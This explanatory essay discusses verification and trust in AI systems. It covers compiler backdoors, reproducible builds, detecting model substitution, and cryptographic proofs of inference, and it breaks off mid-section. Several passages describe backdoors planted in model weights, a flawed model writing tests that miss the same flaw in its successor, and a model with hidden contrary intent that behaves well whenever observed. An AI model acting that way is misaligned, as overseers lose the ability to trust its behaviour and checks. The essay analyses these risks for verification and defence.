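# Can trust be eliminated from AI systems? What verification can and cannot establish

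## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Trusting an AI system means acting on assumptions about it, and about the people who built and run it, without personally checking them. Almost everyone who uses AI does this. Someone who asks a chatbot a question sees little besides the answer, because the computer that produced it is in another company's building. Verification tries to replace such assumptions with evidence. Verifying a claim means establishing it with evidence that the checker can examine, which is currently possible for only some claims about AI.

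The core of an AI system is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and computes a response. The response depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly giving the model examples, measuring how far its responses are from a target, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Because no person writes the weights, an engineer can read every one and still not know how the model will respond to a new question. Ordinary software is easier to check in this respect because people wrote its rules.

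### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose that a hospital uses a model to read patients' records and suggest drug doses to its doctors. The hospital does not own the model. It pays a cloud company for access, and behind each suggested dose stand at least five parties:

- the chip maker, whose processors do the arithmetic and could contain a flaw or a hidden function;
- the cloud operator, which runs the model and could quietly run a cheaper one;
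- the developer, which chose the training data and trained the model;
- the auditor, who examined the model and reported that it was fit for use;
- whoever wrote the safety rules, such as a rule that the model must never suggest more than the maximum dose in the hospital's drug list.

Hospitals depended on distant suppliers before they used AI. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the security engineer Ross Anderson (2020) described how the WannaCry malware infected machines in several British hospitals in May 2017. The hospitals shut down their networks to limit the infection, then found they also had to close their accident and emergency departments, because X-rays reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town. They had standby generators but no standby network. Anderson added that cloud services can be more reliable on average, but that their failures can be bigger, more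 complex and correlated.

Some of this dependence is easy to miss because "system" can mean different things. Anderson listed six meanings, from a single component to the whole arrangement of hardware, software, staff, managers and customers. Vendors and evaluators mostly use the narrow meanings, while a business cares about the widest. A certificate for the chip or the model alone does not cover whether the doctor reads a dose before accepting it.

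### Trusted and trustworthy

Anderson follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in how computer security defines these terms: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. For example, if an NSA employee is seen in an airport toilet selling secret keys to a Chinese diplomat, and nobody authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy. In this sense, the hospital's chip maker is trusted even if nobody at the hospital has ever thought about it.

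In a draft textbook on computer security, Schneider (2007) set a stricter standard for trustworthiness. A trustworthy system should do everything its users expect and nothing else, and it should come with "some compelling basis to believe that to be so". A chip that happens never to fail meets Anderson's definition, but it meets Schneider's only if somebody has good grounds for expecting it not to fail. Verification tries to supply those grounds.

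The trusted base, which security engineers call the trusted computing base, is everything that must work as assumed for a guarantee to hold. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a pipeline in which AI agents write software together with mathematical proofs that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must or must not do. "Zero trust" means that no component is trusted by default, but the pipeline's manifest lists what remains in the trusted base: the small program that checks the proofs, several compilers, the code that reads input files, and the human review of specifications. The analysis does not cover attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

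Philipp's tools stop the agents from altering a specification once reviewers have approved it, but reviewers can approve a wrong one. The hospital likewise has to trust whoever wrote its safety rules. If the drug list gives the wrong maximum for a drug, a flawless check will enforce that maximum. Engineers can shrink a trusted base a good deal, but it is less clear whether they can shrink it to nothing, since each check uses tools that themselves need checking.

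### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers tend to use "trust" more narrowly. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used them to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. In Baier's account, trust is reliance on another person's good will. It leaves the truster open to betrayal because she gives someone the chance to harm her, confident that he will not take it.

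Baier's other example is a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, without trusting anyone. They may also trust the shopkeeper not to want them harmed. People often mix reliance and trust in this way.

Not everyone agrees that good will is what separates trust from mere reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, critics object that people trust strangers without presuming good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some theorists drop the distinction and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low. Others keep it but base it on a different motive in the trusted person, such as moral integrity or an interest in preserving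 the relationship.

On most of these accounts, a machine is a poor candidate for trust. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that doctors and patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no motives and cannot bear blame. If a system misdiagnoses a patient and the patient dies, people blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley compares talk of trusting AI to talk of trusting the sun to rise.

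*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) leaves open whether an AI system could ever be a person, and points out that AI researchers disagree about how to treat current systems. Anthropic, in its document on the character it wants for its model Claude, writes about Claude much as one would about a person. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to have no agency. The paper holds that trusting something is one way of treating it as a person, so a safety argument that depends on preventing agency cannot also depend on the system's honesty. It would have to depend on the system's reliability, as we depend on a calculator's.

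By Baier's standard, much of what engineers call trust is reliance. The assumption that a chip multiplies correctly has nothing to do with good will. The engineers' broader sense is more useful for verification, since an unchecked assumption can be false whether it is about a chip or a person. But Baier's distinction still matters for the hospital. A developer that conceals a known defect has betrayed the hospital, which is worse than missing the defect and calls for a different response. The distinction also matters when people ask whether a model has good values, because they are asking about something close to good will, and a record of dependable behaviour does not settle that.

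### Four claims the hospital might want checked

Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The hospital is the verifier. The prover is usually the cloud operator or the developer. Call the model that the hospital has paid for M. There are four claims about it that the hospital might want to check, in rough order of difficulty:

1. **This answer came from model M.** The claim is false if the cloud operator ran a smaller, cheaper model under the same name.
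2. **The developer trained M as stated.** The claim is false if, say, the developer promised to leave certain patients' records out of the training data and used them anyway.
3. **M obeys rule R.** Let R be the rule about maximum doses. The claim is false if there is any record, however unusual, for which M would suggest more than the maximum.
4. **M has the values it appears to have and hides no contrary intent.** Values are the stable aims and priorities that guide a model's choices across situations, and intent is the aim behind a particular action or plan. The claim is false if M favours one manufacturer's drugs whenever a doctor is unlikely to notice.

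A model produces an answer in a single computation. To check which model produced it, someone with the right weights and the same input could, at least in principle, run that computation again. Training is also a past computation, but a huge one, and checking it involves the data as well as the arithmetic.

Whether M obeys a rule is a different sort of question because it covers every input, including those nobody has tried. Philipp describes the same difficulty with solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical problems. A solver that finds a solution can output it for anyone to check. But if it reports that no solution exists, for example that there is no way to attack a network, there is nothing to check unless it also produces a proof. Similarly, a tester could show that M breaks the rule by finding one excessive dose, but couldn't show that M will always obey it by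 observing safe doses, however many there were.

Claims about a model's values are even harder to verify. Nobody has a precise specification of good values to check a model against, and a model whose intentions conflicted with good values would have reason to behave well whenever it might be observed.

Establishing one of these claims does not establish the next. For example, the hospital could know for certain which model suggested a dose, and the dose could still be fatal.

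### Counting the honest parties

Saying that an arrangement "requires trust" is not very informative until one knows how many parties have to behave well. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a way to compare arrangements in "Trust Models", a 2020 essay reprinted in Buterin's *Proof of Stake*. The essay is about blockchains such as Ethereum, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central owner, but the method works elsewhere. Buterin defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people" and asks how many people need to behave as expected, out of how many, what motives they need, and how badly the system fails if the assumption is wrong.

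The answers to "how many" and "out of how many" give a set of categories, which the table applies to the hospital.

| Arrangement | Who must behave as expected | A hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | One particular party | The hospital takes the cloud operator's word for which model ran |
| N of N | Every party, with no backup | A dose is sound only if the chip maker, cloud operator, developer and rule writer all did their jobs |
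| N/2 of N | A majority | Several cloud companies run the same model and the hospital accepts the majority answer |
| Few of N | Some small, fixed number | The checking software is public, and enough people read it to catch a bug |
| 1 of N | Any one party | Ten auditors examine the model, and any one of them can demonstrate a defect |
| 0 of N | Nobody else | The hospital checks the evidence itself |

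A hospital that buys its AI through a cloud company and checks nothing relies on every party in the chain to act as expected. This is the N of N case, which Buterin calls the "dystopian" world. An auditor who would catch a dishonest developer reduces the risk at one point in the chain, because the hospital is harmed there only if both the developer and the auditor fail.

Buterin places 1 of N much closer to 0 of N than to 1 of 1. To a user who deals with one party at a time, 1 of N and 1 of 1 can feel alike, but in a 1 of N system the user can switch to another party if the current one disappears or turns dishonest. Counting parties this way assumes they have some independence from each other. Ten auditors who all depend on the same developer for their income may behave like one auditor, and a majority vote among cloud companies offers little protection against a flaw in a chip they all use.

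The severity of a failure matters too. Buterin distinguishes liveness failures, in which people temporarily cannot do what they want to do, from safety failures, in which something happens that the system was meant to prevent. For the hospital, an outage is a liveness failure and an overdose that the rule fails to block is a safety failure. Proofs can help only with the overdose, because they cannot make a cloud operator keep its servers running.

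In these terms, eliminating trust from a claim means reaching 0 of N, where the claim holds once the check has passed, even if every other party is dishonest. This standard is demanding, and even the bottom row of the table depends on other people, because they made the chips and software in the hospital's own computer. Buterin concedes the point about software, whose correctness usually depends on a few people somewhere noticing the bugs. He compares working hard to get from 1 of N to 0 of N elsewhere to fitting a steel door to a house with open windows. He also grants that blockchain applications are "never fully trustless".

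### Removing trust or placing it well

People who work on these problems disagree about what to aim for, and some want systems that need no trust. Buterin (2015) wrote in *Visions, Part 2* that the average blockchain enthusiast, asked for the technology's main advantage, will predictably answer that it does not require trust. The ambition has since spread to AI. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a decentralised network for auditing AI in which participants stake money, and promises "accountability without requiring trust", with safety resting on incentives instead of good intentions. Customers of Baier's shopkeeper can likewise rely on his wish for profit instead of his good will, but they are still assuming something about how he will behave, and by Buterin's definition that is trust.

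*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, puts cryptographic proofs at one end of a scale and secure hardware at the other. Cryptographic proofs rely on no assumptions beyond mathematics but require an extreme amount of computation. Secure hardware is fast and supports more models, but it shifts trust to the chip manufacturer.

Others want trust to be well placed. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against making more trust the goal, since the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff had trusted too much. She said, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College, she argued that audits are properly connected with trust only because, when done well, they can reveal who is trustworthy and who is not.

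Both sides of the disagreement can accept that a real guarantee leaves nothing to trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as part of what trust is. They differ over how often guarantees are available and how much is worth giving up to get them. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, by blockchain engineers, treats each trust assumption as a drawback because it adds risk, but allows that an assumption can be worth accepting if it brings enough benefit. By that reasoning, the hospital could sensibly go on trusting its chip maker, provided that the system's designer had told the hospital it was doing so.

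## Why does every check rest on something unchecked?

Suppose the hospital decides to trust nobody about maximum doses and writes its own safeguard, a short program that compares each suggested dose with the drug list and blocks any that is too high. Its engineers read every line of the source code, the text that programmers write, and find no mistake. But the processor runs an executable, a string of numbers that another program, the compiler, produces by translating the source code. If the compiler adds something during the translation, reading the source code will not reveal it.

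The engineers could go on to read the compiler's source code. That would not be enough either.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson (1984) built up an attack in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He began with the student puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

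Next he explained how a compiler can pass on information that is missing from its source code. Programmers write the C compiler in C itself, so each version translates the next. Suppose they want C to accept \v for the vertical tab character. They put the character's code number, 11, into the compiler's source code, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v as 11. Every later compiler still translates \v as 11, although the number no longer appears in the source code.

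The attack combines these two tricks:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He added another change, which took effect whenever the compiler translated its own source code. It inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source code.

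After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, but the login program still accepted his password, and recompiling did not change this. Let c(s, b) be the executable produced by compiling source code s with compiler b. If s is the compiler's clean source code and B is the corrupted compiler, then c(s, B) = B. An uncorrupted compiler A, made from the same source code, also satisfies c(s, A) = A. Both compilers reproduce themselves, so a compiler's ability to do so does not show that it is uncorrupted.

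Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports Thompson's later account that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group rebuilt it. The group noticed and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying broke, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what was going on. Others have since attacked compilers in earnest. In 2009, a virus called Win32.Induc infected compilers for the Delphi language, which then infected every program they compiled.

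Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody creates all of their own code. He pointed out that he could also have attacked other software that handles programs, or the low-level instructions inside the processor, where a flaw would be even harder to find. In the lecture's subtitle, he suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important. In Baier's terms, the hidden password was a betrayal, and reading the code would not have exposed it.

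### A second compiler

The main reply to Thompson is diverse double-compiling, an idea Henry Spencer posted in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), proves that it works under stated assumptions and demonstrates it on real compilers.

Let A be the compiler under suspicion and s its published source code. The check needs a second compiler, T, preferably with a different history. In the simplest case, where A's makers say that they built it with a compiler that itself came from s, the steps are:

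1. Compile s with T, giving X = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with X, giving Y = c(s, X).
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will usually look very different from A because T translates code in its own way. But X and an untampered A are translations of the same source code, so they should behave alike and produce identical results when each compiles s. If A contains Thompson's additions, Y will lack them because they were in neither s nor T, and the comparison will fail.

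Wheeler ran the check on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been corrupted on purpose. The check detected the corruption. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler intended as a starting point for building other software, later applied the check to their own work. They used three versions of GCC on three Linux distributions and got identical results every time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three set-ups had so much in common.

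A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless. This is an improvement because programmers are used to reading source code, whereas reviewing a large executable is impractical. A mismatch does not prove an attack, since an ordinary defect or a date stored in the file can also cause a mismatch.

The check still assumes that T doesn't carry the same hidden additions as A. If it did, Y would contain them too, and the match would be worthless. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as nothing in it affects this one compilation. The defender can choose T after the attacker has acted, write it herself, keep it secret, or repeat the check with several different compilers. If she repeats it, an attacker would have to corrupt all of the compilers in compatible ways. In terms of Buterin's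 table, the check moves the defender from 1 of 1 to 1 of N.

### Reproducible builds

A simpler practice guards against tampering after developers hand off the source code. Most people download ready-made executables, and an attacker who breaks into the machine that builds them can add malicious code there. This happened to SolarWinds, whose compromised software led to a data breach across several US government branches in 2020. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) defines a build as reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Independent builders can then publish short fingerprints of their results, and users can reject a download whose fingerprint does not match.

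Getting identical files takes work, since many tools record the date or process files in an arbitrary order. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has worked on this since 2014. In May 2026 its release team announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages and began blocking new ones that fail the test (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*), though a follow-up message allowed for exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *Re*). According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, over 98% of packages have been reproduced.

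The benefit depends on somebody rebuilding the software, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found that very few independent verifiers exist. Rebuilding can also miss Thompson's attack, because builders who all use the same corrupted compiler will produce the same corrupted file, with matching fingerprints.

### The regress argument

Each of these defences removes one assumption and leaves another. After Wheeler announced the dissertation on a security mailing list, Gadi Evron (2009) replied that the problem could go up and down the chain of trust forever, until at some point one takes something on blind faith. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

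1. Every check uses some tool, such as a compiler, a proof checker, a microscope or a trained person.
2. If the tool is faulty, the check can give the wrong result.
3. To rule out a fault, one has to check the tool, which takes another tool or the same one again.
4. A tool cannot vouch for itself, as the corrupted compiler that reproduces itself shows.
5. Nobody can carry out an endless series of checks.
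6. Therefore, every finished check rests on at least one tool that the checker has not fully checked.

The argument looks sound, and it rules out "trustless" verification in the literal sense. Its conclusion is that each check leaves something unchecked, which does not imply that some particular thing can never be checked. In diverse double-compiling, the defender leaves T unchecked while she examines A, but she can then examine T using A or a third compiler. She must still assume that the compilers do not all share a flaw.

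The argument also doesn't establish how large the unchecked part must be. Guix, a project that distributes a complete operating system, has tried to make it tiny. According to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), more than 22,000 software packages now trace back to a program of 357 bytes. This program does almost nothing except turn pairs of typed digits into bytes. It builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and so on up to small compilers and eventually GCC. The source code of the 357-byte program is a list of its own bytes with comments, so a patient person can compare the two by eye, checking 714 digits in all.

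This is about as close as anyone has come to ending the regress in something a person can inspect, but much remains uninspected. Guix's build process also uses a ready-made driver program of about 25 mebibytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, and the project had not yet dealt with the Linux kernel. The processor could have a hidden flaw. Even reading the 357 bytes requires software to display them, and Thompson's demonstration included a corrupted version of a tool that programmers use to inspect executables. An engineer can display the bytes on several unrelated machines, but must again assume that the machines do not share a flaw.

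The regress rules out certainty, but verification still makes attacks harder. An attacker who once needed to corrupt one compiler must now corrupt several, or hide something in 357 bytes that anyone can read. Wheeler accepted that people cannot avoid trusting others, and saw the problem as their lack of a practical way to check independently what they were trusting.

### Science and mathematics

The same is true outside computing. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that much of what we call knowledge rests on things the knower has not checked. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produces one kind of short-lived particle. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. No one person could have done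 the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached.

Hardwig's formula for this is that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. A layman can check on an expert, but mostly by asking other experts, which only extends the chain. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites Hardwig's 1991 follow-up paper for the point that gathering evidence is often too slow or too expensive for one scientist.

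Mathematics also depends on trust, even though following a proof takes no laboratory. Hardwig admitted that he could not read the mathematics behind relativity and might never be able to. Mathematicians also accept proofs that turn out to have flaws. Granville (2023) discusses several in *Accepted proofs*, including some that their authors could repair because the overall plan was robust. He also asks whether anyone can verify the claims of an automated prover, which raises the same regress with a proof checker in place of the compiler.

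Hardwig thought that a sound chain of authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The evidence for the particle measurement was spread across dozens of people.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, accepts that scientists depend on each other but denies that they have to trust each other. They can act on the assumption that a colleague is competent and trying to get things right, without assuming that she has succeeded. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow an unsure stranger's directions and still ask the next person he meets. Engineers use "trust" broadly enough to include this, because the hiker assumes that the stranger is trying to help. But Machery's account describes sensible checking well, and someone who repeats Wheeler's test with another compiler does much the same as the hiker.

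### From compilers to models

*Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Thompson's lesson to neural networks. Training resembles compiling because a program turns material that people can read into numbers that they cannot. Anyone able to alter those numbers, called weights, could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to specially crafted inputs.

The analogy fails because training code sets out how to adjust the weights, not which dose to suggest for which patient. A compiler's source code does set out what the compiler should do, so once a check has tied the executable to it, an engineer can find out the rest by reading. Even with perfect proof that M's weights came from the stated code and data, engineers would still have to discover how M behaves. Diverse double-compiling does not carry over either, because it needs two separate routes to exactly the same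 file, and there is no reason to expect two independently written training programs to produce the same weights.

A closer parallel is that models now write much of the code that AI companies use to build and test the next models, just as each C compiler translates its successor. If a model has a flaw, deliberate or not, it might write tests that miss the same flaw in the next model. Passing those tests would then be little evidence that the new model lacks the flaw, since a corrupted compiler can also reproduce itself successfully.

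In some ways this loop is easier to check than Thompson's. His changes left no trace in any source code, whereas people can read the code that a model writes. A flaw in a model would also have to survive a new training run, while Thompson's compiler copied its additions exactly. But models write a great deal of code, and bad code can look harmless. Wheeler's dissertation describes a 2003 attempt to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel with two new lines that used "=" where a reader would expect "==". Developers caught it because their change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy.

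In another way, the loop is harder to police. Thompson's compiler matched fixed patterns in the source code, so an unrelated edit could disable the attack by accident. A capable model can recognise what code is for even after somebody has rewritten it.

The LessWrong post predicts that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will not be able to hide their weights from a defender the way Thompson's compiler hid its additions. That is more plausible if the model under suspicion did not write the defender's inspection tools. If it did, the defender is like someone checking A with only A. She needs a counterpart to T, meaning tests or inspection software that the model had no part in writing. People could write them, or a model from another company could, if it does not have the same flaw.

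## Can a user check which model gave an answer?

The first claim on the hospital's list, that an answer came from model M, is the easiest of the four to prove. The hospital has reason to want proof, because a cloud operator could save money on every request by running a smaller model. A less drastic way to save money is to quantize M, storing its weights with fewer digits. A quantized model needs less memory and often runs faster, but its answers differ slightly from the original's.

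### Evidence of substitution

The clearest evidence comes from grey-market resellers, which offer access to well-known models through their own interfaces where official services are expensive or unavailable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers, whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by sending questions that models tend to answer differently and comparing the responses with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model.

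One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score within two percentage points of each other on a set of hard science questions, so a customer might not notice the switch. On harder mathematics, the gap is 11 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. Yet the closest match at all three was still Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either the matching method missed a substitution or something else about the service made the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on services they had set up themselves, where it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. They treat a match as supporting evidence of substitution rather than proof.

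These resellers do not disclose where they get their models, while a large cloud company under contract to a hospital has more to lose. But honest providers make mistakes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely next words. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

### Testing from the outside

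The cheapest check is to compare the service's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how alike the answers are. Let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which answers a and b agree, let x and x′ be answers from the service, and let y and y′ be answers from the genuine copy. The test computes

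D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To find how large D can get by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recomputes D. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), about ten samples per prompt were enough to detect a range of alterations with a median power (the chance of detecting a real alteration) of 77.4%.

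A provider that expects such tests can often beat them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated a provider that sent only a fifth of its requests to a quantized version of a large Llama model, and the test did no better than chance. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, but these were correct only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because a provider can instruct it to give a different one. A provider can also learn to recognise test questions and send only those to the real model.

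Newer tests are cheaper and harder to spot. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models priced, and it detected substitutions at high rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. However, a change in the instructions that accompany a request can also cause the test to flag the correct model.

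All of these tests need a genuine reference for comparison. One is easy to find when the weights are public, or when the suspect is a reseller and the developer's own service is available. But if the hospital suspects the developer of a private model, it can only compare today's answers with earlier ones.

### How a proof of inference works

Cryptography offers much stronger evidence, a proof about one particular answer. Running a model to get an answer is called inference, so this is a proof of inference. It begins with a commitment, a short value that fixes some data without revealing it, so that anyone can detect a later substitution.

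The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody should be able to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint. The developer splits M's weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the commitment, remains. The developer can later show that a given block was among a billion by supplying about 30 hashes. The developer can also mix in random values before hashing to stop outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

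A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Soundness means that a false claim passes the check with at most a small, stated probability. A simple example shows part of how someone can check a calculation without repeating it or seeing the numbers.

Suppose one step in the model multiplies the weights 2 and 3 by the inputs 4 and 5 and adds the results. The right answer is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, but the operator claims 24.

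1. Both sides write the two lists as formulas. The weights become 2 + X, which equals 2 when X is 0 and 3 when X is 1. The inputs become 4 + X.
2. The operator must send the product of the two formulas. The true product is X² + 6X + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23. To support its claim of 24, the operator has to send something else, such as X² + 7X + 8.
3. The hospital now picks a random value for X, say 10. The operator's formula gives 178, but (2 + 10) × (4 + 10) is 168, which exposes the lie.

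Two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more than two values of X. If the hospital picks from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, as in the system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the chance that the lie goes undetected is about one in 10³⁷. Longer lists take more rounds. Each round halves the list, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. This method is called the sumcheck protocol.

In a real proof, the hospital does not know the weights, so the operator uses the commitment to show what the weights' formula equals at the chosen X. Some steps in a model, such as taking an exponential, do not fit this kind of arithmetic. The operator handles these steps by showing that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

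A full proof that M produced a dose then goes as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to M's weights.
2. The hospital sends a patient's record and a random number, called a seed. Models usually choose among likely words at random, and the seed fixes those choices.
3. The operator runs M, keeps every intermediate value, and commits to those values too.
4. The operator proves that the answer follows from the last layer of the model, that the last layer's values follow from those of the layer before, and so on back to the patient's record, using the committed weights throughout.
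5. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, the record, the seed and the answer.

The operator normally avoids a long exchange of messages by hashing everything it has sent so far and using the result as the random choice of X. It cannot easily steer the choice, because any change to what it has sent changes the hash. Anyone can then check the finished proof at any time. Wang's *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer separately and links the proofs, gives the chance of a false proof passing as about 3 in 10³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.

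A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, but models normally run on approximate decimal arithmetic, in which the order of additions slightly changes the result. That order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model, with the random choice of words switched off, produced 80 different outputs. To make a proof possible, the operator has to serve a version of the model that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the most likely next word matched the original's at 86% of positions. The hospital would therefore get a proof about a modified version of the model that the developer originally tested.

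### What proofs cost

Proving that a particular model gave an answer takes far more computation than running the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) measured zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on a consumer graphics processor. It took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

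Newer systems are much faster. The table adds two from 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, using figures from Solberg. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | No |
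| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion) | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) write in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. The systems use different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

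At public prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Producing it takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Such proofs are too slow and bulky for every chat message but affordable for a disputed drug dose. Each proof also leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so a developer with a secret model can't use Sable. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default one proof covers only one token of the answer. It also doesn't check the random choice of words, and an answer still passes if the operator cuts it short.

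### Cheaper checks

Operators can avoid most of this overhead if their customers accept weaker evidence. A secure chip can sign a statement about the software it is running, which is fast but requires trust in the chip maker. Other methods still use mathematical checks but apply them to less of the computation.

Anchuri and colleagues have the operator commit to all the intermediate values of an inference and then reveal only a few. A model consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a value a from the values in the layer before it:

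a = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …),

where the w's are weights and φ is a fixed function. The hospital picks a unit in the last layer at random and checks this equation for it. It then picks one of the units that fed into it, checks that one, and continues back to the input. Checking scattered units would be simpler, but in the experiments two models often had nearly the same values in early layers and differed mainly in later ones. Following a path also ties the output to the real input, which the operator cannot change.

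On Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB, and reveals some of the weights. The method distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version in every test. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate values that would make a false answer pass, but every attempt failed across about 3.5 million paths.

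The method does not guarantee that every kind of cheating will be caught. An operator that runs a different model changes values throughout the calculation, so almost any path will reveal it. But if an operator alters a single unit in a layer of N units, a random path has only a 1/N chance of going through that unit and exposing the change. If N is 4,096, the hospital would need about 12,000 random paths for a 95% chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues point out that even a small chance of detection adds up for an operator that cheats on thousands of requests, especially if the penalty is large. That might deter routine substitution, but it does not protect a patient who receives a single altered dose. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion weights, though that result comes from a single run.

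If the hospital can pay two operators and assume that at least one is honest, it can have both run M and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the operators can narrow the dispute to the first step where their calculations diverge, and the hospital checks only that step. In Buterin's terms, this is a 1 of N arrangement. It requires both operators to run exactly the same arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR for the approximate arithmetic that operators use. At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random amount gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature setting T, and outputs the token with the highest total. If the operator and the checker use the same seed, they add the same random amounts, so any difference between their tokens must come from the scores.

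To check an answer, the checker feeds the whole text into a trusted copy of M, which is faster than writing the answer afresh. Let t be the token in the answer and v the token that the checker's copy would have chosen. The checker computes

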